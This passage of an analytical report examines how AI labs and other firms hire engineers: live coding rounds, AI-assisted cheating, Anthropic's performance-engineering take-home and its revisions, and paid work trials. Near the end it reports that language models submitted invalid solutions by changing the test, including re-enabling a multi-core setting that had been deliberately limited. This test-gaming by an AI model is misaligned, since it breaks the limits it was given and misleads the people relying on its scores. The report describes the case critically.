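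In the live screen, the candidate spends 50 to 60 minutes with an engineer in a shared online editor. The interviewer sets a practical task, answers questions about it and adds requirements along the way. One reported task, listed in Exponent's *Deconstructing interviews at AI companies*, is to find a program's longest-running function from samples of its stack trace, the list of functions it is in the middle of running. Suppose six samples, taken a second apart, look like this:

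1. main
2. main > load
3. main > load > parse
4. main > load > parse
5. main > load > parse
6. main

A good candidate would ask what "longest-running" means before writing any code. If a function's total includes time spent in the functions it calls, the answer is main, which appears in all six samples. If only a function's own work counts, the answer is parse, which is the innermost function in three of them. The interviewer might next let parse call itself. A sample could then be main > load > parse > parse, and a program that counted names would count parse twice in the same second.

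Later coding rounds work in the same way but may focus on one subject. Candidates for infrastructure jobs report building a web crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, and then making it fetch several pages at once. Two workers may then fetch the same page if both check the list of visited pages before either adds it. To prevent this, the program has to check the list and add the page in a single step that no other worker can interrupt.

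If a candidate solves a problem with a standard library, Anthropic's interviewers may ask them to rebuild the data structure by hand. The interviewers press candidates to justify their choices, but interviewing.io found less time pressure than at OpenAI or Meta.

Scoring is the least documented part. At Anthropic, the interviewers try to agree on a decision, and the hiring manager decides if they can't, so in principle a strong round can make up for a weak one.

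It is also unclear how much talking while coding counts. The interviewing.io guide *OpenAI’s Interview Process & Questions* praises an engineer who explained every decision as he worked. But *Deep data dives*, a collection from the same company, concludes from more than 100,000 interviews that "talk is cheap". If that holds at the labs, live coding depends less on verbal speed than its critics fear.

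### Puzzles and practical tasks

The usual alternative to a practical task is an algorithm puzzle like those on LeetCode, a website of practice problems. A typical example is the whiteboard problem in the stress experiment, which was to find the longest stretch of text without a repeated character. The slow solution checks every possible stretch. The fast one extends a window along the text one character at a time and, if the new character is already in the window, moves the left edge past the earlier copy. Someone who has seen this trick can write it down in minutes, but a good engineer who hasn't may not find it in time.

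OpenAI's questions are closer to the work an engineer might do on the job, according to interviewing.io. They include building a data store that keeps old versions, so that a user can look up what a value was at a past time. A simple solution lists the changes in chronological order and finds the right one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 20 steps for a million entries.

That is still a question about algorithms. "Practical" describes the setting more than the knowledge a candidate needs, which is why OpenAI's recruiter still tells people to revise algorithms. An anonymous candidate in Glassdoor's *Anthropic Interview Questions* similarly described Anthropic's questions as "not purely LeetCode-style".

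Practical tasks look more like work samples and probably depend less on a single trick, but they leak just as easily. The task of building a bank's transaction system has circulated on forums and YouTube, and Anthropic still uses it.

Nobody seems to have compared how well the two kinds of question predict performance. However, Azoulay, Reavis and King (2023), in *interviewing.io*, recount that older puzzles, such as how many golf balls fit into a Boeing 747, went out of favour with employers after Google showed that skill at them didn't predict job performance.

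### Research rounds

Candidates for research jobs also get rounds about models, though less information is available about these. In a debugging round, such as the one reported at DeepMind, the candidate gets a machine learning program that runs but gives bad results. For example, a language model should learn to predict each word from the words before it. If a mistake in the code also gives it access to the next word, the training error falls almost to zero, which a candidate could mistake for success, but the model produces nonsense when it has to continue a text.

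In an implementation round, the candidate writes part of a model. One natural choice is attention, the component of a transformer that combines information from different words:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the words, d is the number of entries in each row of Q and K, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. An interviewer can check whether the candidate has only memorised the formula by asking why it divides by √d. Each score is a sum of d products. If the products are independent and each has a variance of 1, the sum has a variance of d, and dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1. Without this step, softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one word.

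Other rounds are discussions. Interview Query's *OpenAI Interview Questions & Process Guide (2025)* tells research candidates to expect questions on model designs, training methods and recent papers. IGotAnOffer's *Anthropic interview questions* mentions research brainstorming and, in some cases, a detailed discussion of a past project. Candidates who defend their own paper can't look up the answers beforehand, and if the paper was jointly written, the interviewer can find out which parts the candidate understands. But candidates who discuss different work are hard to score on one scale.

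### How much one person's scores vary

Hiring managers like live coding partly because it seems standardised. As Behroozi and colleagues explain, a company can draw on a shared bank of questions, score answers against set criteria and train new interviewers easily. In theory, it shouldn't matter much which interviewer a candidate gets.

interviewing.io has data on this. On its platform, engineers practise anonymously with interviewers from large technology companies and startups, who score technical ability from 1 to 4. A score of 3 or more generally means that the person was good enough to advance. The company's founder looked at 299 interviews in early 2016 and found that only about 25% of people performed consistently. Lerner, in *Technical interview performance is kind of arbitrary. Here’s the data*, also reports that strong candidates varied as much as weak ones. The company later repeated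 the analysis with 1,316 interviews of 259 people, in *technical interview performance really is kind of arbitrary*, and the consistent share fell to about 20%. Many people who had once scored 4 had also scored 2.

Lerner estimates that someone who averages about 3 can fail an individual interview as much as 22% of the time. If such a person had to pass three coding rounds with independent results, they would get through only 47% of the time. If the employer allowed one failure, they would get through 88% of the time. Allowing one failure would also help weak candidates. Someone who fails 60% of interviews would pass all three rounds only 6% of the time, but at least two of them 35% of the time.

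These figures come from interviewing.io itself, which had a commercial interest in the result. Azoulay and colleagues explain that at the time the company let engineers practise for free and charged employers for introductions to those who scored in the top tenth. A finding that one interview is unreliable, and that a record of several is better, would help it sell that service.

The sample also differs from applicants at a lab. It leaves out everyone who did only one interview, including people who got a job or gave up after a bad experience. Those who stayed were practising, so some of the variation in their scores may be due to improvement. Different interviewers asked different questions, whereas a lab can ask everyone the same ones. On a four-point scale, someone whose real level lies between 2 and 3 will pass some interviews and fail others even if the interviewers nearly agree about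 them.

Differences in interviewers' strictness don't seem to explain the result, because Lerner found about as much variation after adjusting for them. The data is therefore a good reason not to reject someone after one bad interview. It can't show how reliable Anthropic's or OpenAI's interviews are. It also can't show whether interview performance predicts job performance, because nobody followed the engineers into their jobs.

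### Hidden use of AI

AI assistants have made it harder to know whether an interview score reflects the candidate's own ability. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring* describes an early experiment by interviewing.io to see whether interviewers would notice candidates using AI. In 32 audio-only practice interviews, the company told candidates to use ChatGPT secretly and didn't tell the interviewers. No interviewer reported noticing, and 81% of the candidates weren't worried about being caught.

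Video would have made cheating harder to hide, and interviewers are now more suspicious, but the models are also far better. interviewing.io advised employers to write their own questions because ChatGPT did best when it could draw on published solutions. That advice is now much less useful, since current models can solve unfamiliar problems too.

Woven, a company that runs hiring tests, told The Pragmatic Engineer that it caught 7% to 25% of candidates using AI on tests that banned it, and thought it was missing others. The labs have the same problem, and in October 2024 a co-founder of xAI publicly complained about a cheating interviewee, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI cofounder calls out cheating interviewee* (2024).

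When a coding test is hard, a small number of cheats can make up a large share of those who pass. Suppose 1,000 people take a test that 10% of honest candidates pass. If 100 of the 1,000 secretly use AI and 90% of them pass, the employer will advance 90 cheats and 90 honest candidates. The share of cheats among those who pass rises as the test gets harder for humans. Some of the cheats may be good engineers, but the employer can't tell which ones from their scores.

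Attempts to catch cheats can also harm honest candidates. Interviewers told The Pragmatic Engineer that they had become suspicious of candidates who pause after a question or look away from the screen. Someone who needs 20 seconds to think, or who is slow to find words in a second language, may therefore seem dishonest.

### Anthropic's rules for candidates

Anthropic sets out what it allows in Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), which it last updated on 10 July 2025. The rules depend on the stage:

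- **Written application:** Candidates should write the first draft themselves and may then use Claude to refine it. They may not have Claude write their answers or invent experience.
- **Preparation:** Anthropic encourages candidates to research the company, practise answers and make study guides with Claude.
- **Take-home tests:** Candidates must work without Claude unless the instructions allow it.
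- **Live interviews:** Candidates may not use any AI unless Anthropic says otherwise.

Anthropic prohibits candidates from using AI in live interviews, saying it wants to see how people think through problems in real time. Hello Interview says the ban covers AI autocomplete but not ordinary web searches. OpenAI also prohibits AI in its interviews, according to interviewing.io.

Anthropic uses Claude to develop interview questions and transcribe interviews, but doesn't let it make hiring decisions. The ban on candidates using AI may have exceptions, since IGotAnOffer lists an interview round on language models and prompt engineering. Anthropic promised to review the guidance regularly as AI improved, but in late October 2026 it was still asking applicants not to use Claude in live interviews, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better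 at them* (2026).

### One team drops the coding interview

In October 2026, Felix Rieseberg, a manager at Anthropic, stopped asking candidates to do traditional coding interviews. He has led engineering on Claude's website and on the Claude Code desktop app. In *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026), dated 27 October, he writes that the old interview had been "a weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams, but he thinks it stopped being useful once Claude became better than candidates at small programming challenges.

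Many news sites reported this as company policy. Qué! titled its 2026 article *Anthropic deja de pedir programación en las entrevistas* ("Anthropic stops asking for programming in interviews"). The French site Developpez.com, in *Un responsable technique d'Anthropic déclare que l'entretien de programmation est mort*, called Rieseberg the company's head of recruitment and suggested that Anthropic was about to abandon the practice. Rieseberg wrote in a summary of the post that the coding interview is dead "at least for my team", so people who apply to other teams will probably still face one.

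Rieseberg hasn't settled on a replacement. TechSpot reports that he currently searches résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking, and has asked other managers for better ideas. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents.

His evidence against the interview is that his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how good they are at such tests. This evidence is weak because of range restriction, since most of those engineers presumably had to pass a coding interview to get the job. He also describes fairly new engineers overtaking colleagues who are probably better coders, but that comparison has the same flaw.

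The argument that the job has changed is stronger, because an engineer who rarely writes code by hand doesn't need to write it quickly in front of an interviewer. But a test can predict performance without copying the job. People who can write a program themselves may be better at noticing when Claude has written a bad one, and Rieseberg gives no evidence that they aren't.

Portfolios have problems too. Claude can build a prototype in a weekend, so the finished product shows little about who made the decisions unless someone asks. Judging "taste" without a scoring guide is also close to running an unstructured interview. Seldo similarly criticises employers who hire for "hunger" and "taste". He thinks nobody can define either term, and suspects that "hunger" is a code word for youth.

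### Ban AI, meet in person or allow it

Anthropic and OpenAI ban AI in live interviews by default and rely on interviewers to notice cheating. The trading firm Jane Street has kept most of its coding rounds free of AI. It has also been trying out rounds that test students on software design, checking code and using AI models, according to its *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* (November 2026).

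Banning AI means the interview tests what a candidate can do alone. Work samples have an average validity of 0.33, which gives some reason to think that unaided coding tests once predicted job performance, but the studies behind that figure tested people on tasks that were part of their jobs. Unaided coding makes up less of an engineer's job each year, and no lab has published evidence that these tests still predict success.

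A ban on AI is easier to enforce when candidates are interviewed in person. TechSpot reports that in ZipRecruiter's October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers, 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test with the initial application, and around 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions. A supervised test measures the same skill as a remote test taken honestly, so it addresses cheating but not the ways AI has changed the job. In-person tests also require travel, which is especially hard for applicants abroad, and may make nervous candidates feel more closely watched. Nobody seems to have shown that test scores predict job performance better after the switch to supervised or in-person sessions.

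Other employers let candidates use AI and grade their judgment. In October 2025, Meta replaced one of its two final-stage coding rounds with an hour-long round in which candidates can use an AI assistant in a chat window. They fix a bug, add a feature and make the code handle larger inputs. King reports in *Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview* that interviewers grade problem-solving, code quality, testing and communication, as they do in the round without AI.

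Canva, which makes design software, expects candidates to use AI on open-ended tasks, such as building a system to manage take-offs and landings at a busy airport. Its interviewers assess how well candidates direct the AI, how they handle vague requirements and whether they understand the code they submit, according to Hörnlund (2025) in *AI Interview Success*.

These rounds, like Mechanize's three-hour build, are closer to what engineers now do. They also make secret AI use largely pointless, which was one of Meta's reasons for the change. Newton, in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*, claims that Canva's new interviews provide "strong predictive signals about candidate performance". But the post gives no data, and it appeared soon after a pilot, when Canva could have known little about how its new hires were doing.

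Allowing AI also creates new sources of error. Newton found that candidates with little experience of AI tools often struggled. This may be a real weakness, but a good engineer could fix it in a few weeks on the job. Jane Street tells students that they don't need a polished way of working with agents.

The assistant can be unreliable. One senior candidate told King that Claude Sonnet worked very well in Meta's practice environment, then repeatedly gave wrong answers to a simple maze problem in the interview. Several candidates suspect that Meta instructs the assistant to give less help than it could. Doing this for everyone may improve the test, because candidates have to think for themselves. But scores become less reliable if some candidates happen to get worse answers than others.

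Meta is in the best position to find out whether AI-assisted interviews work, because its candidates take one coding round with AI and one without, and interviewers grade both on the same four criteria. It could compare each score with the performance of the people it hires and see whether adding the AI-assisted round predicts performance better than the other round alone. A lab could do the same by adding one AI-assisted round to its existing interviews. Rieseberg's team can't make that comparison for new hires because it no longer has a coding score.

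## Take-home tests: Anthropic's performance engineering test

Rieseberg stopped giving coding tests once Claude outperformed candidates on them. Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimisation team, had run into the same problem earlier but decided to keep rewriting his test. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) seems to be the most detailed public account of any lab's hiring test.

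Performance engineers make programs run faster on the expensive chips that train and run AI models. In November 2023, Anthropic was about to train Claude 3 Opus and had too few of these engineers for the number of chips it was buying. Hume posted on Twitter asking people to email the company, and more promising candidates replied than Anthropic could handle through its normal interviews. He spent two weeks building a take-home test to choose among them.

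### A slow program on an imaginary chip

Candidates receive a working but slow program and have to make it faster. The program runs on a fictional chip, simulated on the candidate's own computer. The simulator counts how many clock cycles, the ticks that set a chip's pace, the program takes, and a lower count is a better score.

*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), a test-taker's write-up of the version Anthropic later released, describes how the program moves 256 "walkers" down a tree. The tree has one node at the top and two below each node, ending in a row of 1,024. Every node and every walker holds a number. At each node, the program combines the two numbers and scrambles the result with a fixed formula. The walker goes left if the new number is even and right if it is odd.

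Suppose a walker carrying 9 reaches a node holding 5. In binary, these are 1001 and 0101. The program writes a 1 wherever the digits differ, which gives 1100, or 12. If the formula turns 12 into 7, the walker carries 7 down to the right. After the bottom row, it starts again from the top. Each of the 256 walkers takes 16 steps, for a total of 4,096.

The slowest version of the program needs 147,734 cycles, about 36 for each step, because it does one small thing at a time. The chip in Hume's original test offered three ways to do more at once:

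- **Several cores:** A core is a complete processor. The walkers never affect each other, so four cores could take 64 walkers each.
- **One instruction on many numbers:** The chip can apply the same operation to eight numbers together, which moves eight walkers for the price of one.
- **Several instructions per cycle:** In one cycle, the chip can do up to 12 single calculations, six calculations on groups of eight, two reads from memory, two writes and one choice. The candidate has to arrange the program to fill these slots, and no instruction can use a result from the same cycle.

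Memory is the main obstacle. Each step needs the number stored at the walker's current node, and the chip can read only two of these numbers per cycle. The 4,096 reads therefore take at least 2,048 cycles, however well the candidate arranges the arithmetic. Some attempts seem to have stalled near this limit. Claude Opus 4 got down to 2,164 cycles after many hours. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 in about half an hour, for $3, then barely improved over two more hours.

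The program can get past the limit because all 256 walkers start at the same node, so it can read that number once and use it for all of them. The next three rows hold only two, four and eight numbers, so the program can read these in advance and pick the right one for each walker. The walkers pass through the top four rows twice in 16 steps, so this removes half the reads. The test-taker combined this method with careful packing of instructions and finished at 1,218 cycles.

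### Why not a 50-minute interview?

Hume's main objection to ordinary interviews is that they are too short. Engineers rarely have to finish code in under an hour, and making a program faster starts with understanding an unfamiliar system. It may also require building tools to find out which parts are slow. He gave candidates four hours, which is still less than most real tasks take.

Candidates also work in their own editor, with nobody watching and no need to explain themselves. The students in the North Carolina State experiment did better under similar conditions. Anthropic normally bans AI in take-home tests, but Hume allowed it in this one because engineers use it at work. He expected a longer problem to be too hard for a model to finish alone, so candidates would still have to show their own skill.

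Hume tried to leave as little as possible to luck. The test has many separate improvements to find, so the result doesn't depend mostly on whether a candidate happens to have one clever idea. Even strong candidates run out of time with things left to try. The test requires no knowledge of deep learning, which Hume thought good engineers could learn on the job.

An outside engineer's commentary, *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, calls the test an "OK proxy" for work on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip. On real chips, some instructions take longer than others, and recently used data is quicker to fetch. The test's imaginary chip has neither complication, so someone could do well on the test and still have a lot to learn.

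### How Claude caught up

Because candidates could use Claude, each new model raised the score that someone with no skill could get. By May 2025, more than half of candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This did limited harm because Anthropic hired only a small share of the people who took the test. It mainly needed to tell the best candidates apart, and they still outperformed Claude.

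Then Hume tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which wrote a faster program than almost anyone had in four hours. He found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started version 2 of the test there. Candidates now began with code that ran in 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the slowest program (Anthropic, 2026). Hume also removed the multiple cores, which Claude already handled well, and added some new features to the chip.

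Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, because finding a free four-hour block was delaying candidates by weeks. He had originally chosen four hours because candidates wanted time to recover if they got stuck. Speed probably matters more in the shorter test. Hume says people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. Someone who needs 90 minutes for this has 30 minutes left to improve the program, half as long as a typical candidate.

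Version 2 lasted several months. An early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing mark in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that memory made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around the problem, and after two hours it had equalled the best human score, set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

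Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He didn't want to, partly because a ban is hard to enforce. He also thought that since people still contribute a lot to his team's work alongside AI, a test should be able to show how. Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude did alone. Hume worried that Claude works so fast that candidates would always be trying to understand what it had just done, and that their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

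Hume based his first attempt at a replacement on a difficult problem he had solved at Anthropic. The task was to swap the rows and columns of a table of numbers without making several requests to the same section of memory at once, which causes delays. Claude helped him build the test in less than a day. Opus 4.5 then avoided the swap by rearranging the entire calculation, an approach he hadn't considered. When he ruled this out, Claude got stuck, but it solved the problem once he let it think for longer. He concluded that so many engineers had worked on similar problems that Claude had plenty of examples to learn from.

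For the next attempt, he wanted something Claude would have seen very little of. The third version of the test is a set of puzzles inspired by the games of the studio Zachtronics, in which players program tiny, awkward machines. Candidates have very few kinds of instruction to work with and try to solve each puzzle using as few instructions as possible.

These puzzles reward unusual tricks. Suppose a program must keep track of whether the last number was odd, but has nowhere to store the answer. The programmer can write the same loop twice, and have the program jump to the second copy after an odd number and back to the first after an even one. The copy that is running then shows whether the last number was odd.

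Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried, and his colleagues confirmed that people who knew the problem less well than he did could still beat the model. Candidates get no debugging tools. They can print intermediate results or have an AI model build a debugger in a few minutes, and Hume treats that choice as part of the test.

Anthropic was slower to replace its live interview questions. In 2023, Hume wrote one meant to require more problem-solving than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. As of January 2026, Anthropic still used the question because its other live questions weren't any more resistant to AI.

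### What the models score now

Anthropic published the original problem in January 2026 as an open challenge with no time limit. The released version has a single core, so its scores can be compared with those from version 2. The table adds a newer result from *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, a page by the investment firm Paradigm about a public leaderboard it hosts.

| Clock cycles | Model | Conditions |
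|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's own test software |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual session in Claude Code; about equal to the best human in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the test software |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the test software |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved version of the software |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | One four-hour run in Claude Code at maximum effort |

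*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model outscored every human candidate within two hours. For this result, Anthropic's test software gave the model extra computing power while it worked on the problem. According to a footnote, the model made several attempts and the method selected among them. This score is probably the 1,579 in the table. In an ordinary session, the model only matched the best human, though that was already enough to ruin the test.

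When Hume wrote his account, the fastest human solution made without a time limit was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced. Anthropic refused to publish that solution's score. It invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a résumé.

Fable 5 has since reached 999 cycles, or about four steps per cycle, in four hours, the time limit of Hume's original test. The test-taker who finished at 1,218 had calculated that the arithmetic in their solution would take about 1,092 cycles even with perfect packing, so Fable 5 must have found a way to do less arithmetic. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* had already explained in February that a score below 1,000 was possible. A human may still hold the record, but the lead humans had in January is no longer a reason to think they beat models when given more time.

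Results from short runs have improved too. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 cycles in a single three-hour run, close to a score that Opus 4.5 had needed many hours and special software to reach. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 reached 1,990 cycles in three hours and 1,404 after 48 hours. The newer models may have benefited from solutions that people began posting in January. The puzzles aren't public, so these results don't show whether Fable 5 could solve them.

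Anthropic may still use the puzzles. Its page for Hume's post, last modified in October 2026, still describes three iterations of the test, and the company doesn't seem to have announced a fourth. This is weak evidence, because someone could have edited the page without checking the facts on it. Hume designed the puzzles to defeat Opus 4.5, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The original test lasted more than a year and version 2 about six months. If the puzzles lasted no longer than version 2, Claude could solve them by the summer.

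### "The test proved predictive"

Hume says the original test "proved predictive". He bases this on one candidate who replied to his Twitter post, scored far higher than everyone else and joined in early February 2024. That hire immediately started making Anthropic's programs faster and found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch.

One success like this is only weak evidence that the test works. Suppose the top scorer has a one in four chance of turning out to be outstanding if the test is useless, and a one in two chance if it is good. The success then only doubles the odds that the test is good rather than useless. Hume also picked the example after the new hire had succeeded. Colleagues may have known the new hire's score, which could have led them to offer him more important work or to judge his work more generously.

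The graduates are better evidence. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university, and Hume says the test gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. They had so little on their résumés that the company might not have hired them without it. But he doesn't say how many graduates it hired this way. Six excellent engineers would be impressive out of eight hires, but perhaps no better than usual out of thirty.

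For the puzzle version, Hume reports that scores "correlate well" with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues beat every candidate. He gives no figure for the correlation and doesn't say who judged the past work. Hume valued the original test because it found good people whose résumés didn't show their ability, and the puzzle version would be less useful for this if its scores closely matched past work.

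About 1,000 people took the test in its first year and a half, and dozens of all those who have ever taken it now work at Anthropic. Hume doesn't publish the scores of those hired or any rating of their work. He also doesn't compare them with performance engineers hired through the standard interviews, although some of those engineers started two weeks before his star hire. He says nothing about the 900 or more people Anthropic didn't hire.

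Anthropic could fill some of these gaps by using LinkedIn to look up the people it rejected, as Avery and colleagues did with their applicants. If many of those with low scores now did similar work successfully at other companies, the test would look worse. A correlation between test scores and job performance among the few dozen people it hired would be less informative, because the group is small and its scores cover a narrower range than those of all applicants.

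The original test probably worked well, because it was close to the job, lasted four hours and gave candidates many separate chances to show what they could do. But this judgement is based mostly on the test's design, which has since changed. The star hire and probably most of the graduates took a test that resembled their future work, when the best candidates were still far better than Claude, so their success is little reason to trust the puzzles.

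### Resemblance to the job

Hume regrets replacing a test that resembled real work with one that, in his words, "simulates novel work". He writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have", because Claude has learned from many examples of the problems performance engineers usually face.

The original test was a work sample, while the puzzles are closer to a reasoning test. They may show how quickly someone learns an unfamiliar system, which is useful in a job that changes every few months. But a problem can be hard for Claude simply because it is rare in the training data, which doesn't make it important at work.

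The puzzles seem to miss much of the job as Hume describes it. His engineers now spend their time debugging difficult problems, designing systems, working out how to verify that those systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. These tasks are hard to score objectively and take a lot of time or shared background knowledge. The puzzles involve them only when a candidate has to decide how to debug a solution, and they don't seem to include a large body of Claude's code for the candidate to check.

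On the first day after Anthropic released the original test, nobody submitted a valid solution below 1,300 cycles. Every entry that claimed such a score came from a language model that had changed the tests to make the task easier. One model noticed that the simulator could support several cores, found that using them didn't help, and "fixed" the setting that Anthropic had deliberately limited to one core.

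Many of the people who sent these in presumably hadn't noticed. A candidate who did would have shown the judgment that Hume's team needs from engineers who supervise Claude. A take-home test could test for this deliberately by giving everyone the same impressive but faulty AI work and asking whether they would accept it. Candidates could have another model check it, so the test would still get easier as models improved, but it would at least resemble the job.

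Seldo suggests a different exercise for junior engineers. One language model plays a customer, the candidate builds something with the help of a second model, and the employer sees which candidates work out what the customer needs. The hard part is then deciding what to build rather than writing the code. An AI agent could probably question the customer too, so the exercise may not stay hard for long.

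### Unpaid hours, carers and cheating

People usually complain that take-home tests waste candidates' time. Fortune reported in 2024 that applicants were spending hours on preparation and assignments with no guarantee of a job, and that this was especially hard on unemployed people applying to several companies. If 1,000 people each spent four hours on Hume's test, they would spend 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work. If 50 of them were hired, that would be 80 hours of candidates' time per hire.

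A simulator can score the entries automatically, so the test takes very little of the employer's time. An interview takes as much of the company's time as the candidate's, which gives the company a reason not to waste either. With a take-home test, the company can make the test an hour longer or give it to another thousand candidates with almost no extra work.

Hume replies that the test should be interesting enough to be worth doing. Many candidates kept going after their four hours were up because they were enjoying it. On Hacker News, someone who had done take-home tests for several AI labs called it the second most interesting so far. But people who like optimisation problems are the most likely to finish one and discuss it online, and Hume gives no figure for how many candidates never started.

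Strict time limits, if enforced, help carers and people who work long shifts, because they have the fewest hours to spare. In *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* (2026), a programmer planned to spend an hour on the released test but was still working on it four days later, and cut the cycle count to 1,524. The best human score in two hours was about 1,790. Another person wrote on Hacker News that they had reached 1,112 after a week of evenings.

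This is a good argument against the unlimited time that *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* favours. An untimed test is fairer to people who think slowly, but it gives an advantage to those with more free time. Hume's change to two hours makes the test easier to fit into a weekend but puts more pressure on slow readers. An employer can reduce these problems by letting candidates choose when to start and giving extra time to those who need it. It can also pay candidates, as several AI safety organisations do.

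AI has made cheating a much more serious objection to take-home tests. A ban on AI is even harder to enforce when nobody is watching, but if the employer allows AI, the model may do all the work. Candidates can also get help from a friend or find the answers online. Fortune reported that one manager was considering abandoning questions that had leaked onto LeetCode.

One remedy is to allow AI and examine how candidates use it. *The Interview That Ships to Production*, from the investment platform AngelList, describes a take-home exercise that records every keystroke and the candidate's conversation with the AI. Reviewers can see whether someone checked the AI's suggestions or accepted the first plausible answer. Candidates who pass then have a follow-up interview. The recording gives the employer much better evidence than the finished program does, but candidates know that someone may examine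 every pause and mistake, which Hume's candidates did not have to worry about.

Discussing the finished work with the candidate is less intrusive. Mechanize does this after its three-hour build. The discussion makes it harder for candidates to submit a program that somebody else wrote. But it also brings back some of the pressure of a live interview and takes up engineers' time, so the employer loses some of the advantages of a take-home test.

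### Mercor, Cognition and others

Mercor, which supplies experts to help train AI models, used to give its own job candidates take-home tests. In Glassdoor's *Applied AI Engineer Interview* (2025), an applicant for an engineering job there described an open-ended task to improve the efficiency of a batching system, which processes jobs in groups.

Mercor has dropped such assignments. Its head of product, Osvald Nitski, explained the change in July 2026 on the podcast 20VC (2026). Flanagan (2026), in *Mercor Killed the Take-Home Test. It Didn’t Solve Interviewing*, relays the interview from a report in The Times of India. Nitski said Mercor wanted people with good judgment who wouldn't just "regurgitate what comes out of Claude". Candidates now work at a whiteboard and discuss how they would design systems and experiments. Mercor has kept one round to test whether they can use AI tools.

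A whiteboard interview makes it much harder for candidates to pass off Claude's work as their own, but it also means someone watches them work, which Hume wanted to avoid. Flanagan objects that employers never showed that whiteboard interviews cleanly measure engineering ability, and that interviewers will disagree unless they ask consistent questions and score answers against a shared standard. He was writing for SocialTalent, which sells interviewer training, but research on structured interviews supports him.

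Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, takes the opposite view on AI. Flanagan reports that Emily Cohen, its head of people and operations, told Business Insider that banning AI in interviews is "like asking a kid to take a math test without a calculator". She thinks candidates should be free to use AI for most of the work they would do in the job. But schools do ban calculators when they want to know whether a child understands arithmetic, and an employer may similarly want to know whether an engineer can follow code without help.

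Three other AI coding startups, Lovable, Cursor and Kilo, still prefer work trials and take-home projects, which they think are better for judging both technical and personal skills. Flanagan infers from the disagreement that the format can't matter much, since companies would otherwise have settled on one by now, but that seems wrong. Companies would converge only if they could see which format worked, and neither he nor any of the companies he discusses gives figures on how candidates performed after being hired. The companies may also need people with different skills. An hour at a whiteboard can show a lot about how well someone designs experiments, but a company may need to watch a candidate work for several days to judge whether they can finish a product with AI agents.

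## Paid work tests, work trials and fellowships

METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI test candidates on realistic work before making an offer, and METR and Epoch pay them for much of it. Running these tests is a lot of work for a small organisation, because its few senior people have to design and grade them and look after candidates during a trial.

### Three hiring processes

METR usually assesses candidates through some combination of a code screen, take-home work tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, according to its *Careers* page. It covers travel and lodging and pays candidates for the tests and the trial, although visa rules can prevent this. METR's 2026 job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* says METR judges candidates mainly by the work tests and can be flexible about the trial.

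METR's trials used to be much longer. *General Expression of Interest*, written when METR was part of the Alignment Research Center, gives one to four weeks as the ideal length. A later METR page still describes a trial of a few weeks as typical. METR doesn't seem to have explained the change. It may have found that it could already learn most of what it needed from the work tests, or that long trials deterred people with jobs.

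Apollo Research asks for a CV and some short answers, then holds a half-hour call. Candidates who pass do a take-home task of two to two and a half hours that resembles the job, according to Apollo's *We're hiring*. They then typically have three one-hour interviews about real work and a final hour with leadership. Apollo doesn't say whether it pays for the take-home task.

At Epoch AI, reviewers read anonymised answers to the first application questions before they look at any CVs. Candidates then do a screening task and meet one to three staff members, and those who get through do a paid task of five to ten hours. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* describes this version of the process, which dates from July 2025 or earlier. For another role, Epoch AI replaces the screening task with a coding interview and a technical interview but keeps the paid task.

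| Organisation | First screen | Main task done alone | Interviews | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Code screen | Paid work tests | Technical and behavioural | About two days in person, paid |
| Apollo | CV, short answers, 30-minute call | 2 to 2.5 hours | Usually three of an hour each, then one with leadership | None listed |
| Epoch | Anonymised answers, then a task of 20 minutes to a few hours | 5 to 10 hours, paid, graded anonymously | With one to three staff | The paid task serves as the trial |

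Epoch puts its longest task last, so few people have to do it. Apollo puts a shorter one before the main interviews. This saves staff time, but more candidates do the task and get nothing for it.

### What anonymous grading removes

When work is graded anonymously, the grader doesn't know the candidate's name, sex, university or current employer, or, importantly in a small field, whether the candidate is a friend. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) scored candidates numerically when it hired two analysts, partly because its staff were likely to know some of the applicants and have opinions about them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to AI safety. *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round* is one of the most detailed accounts of such a hiring process.

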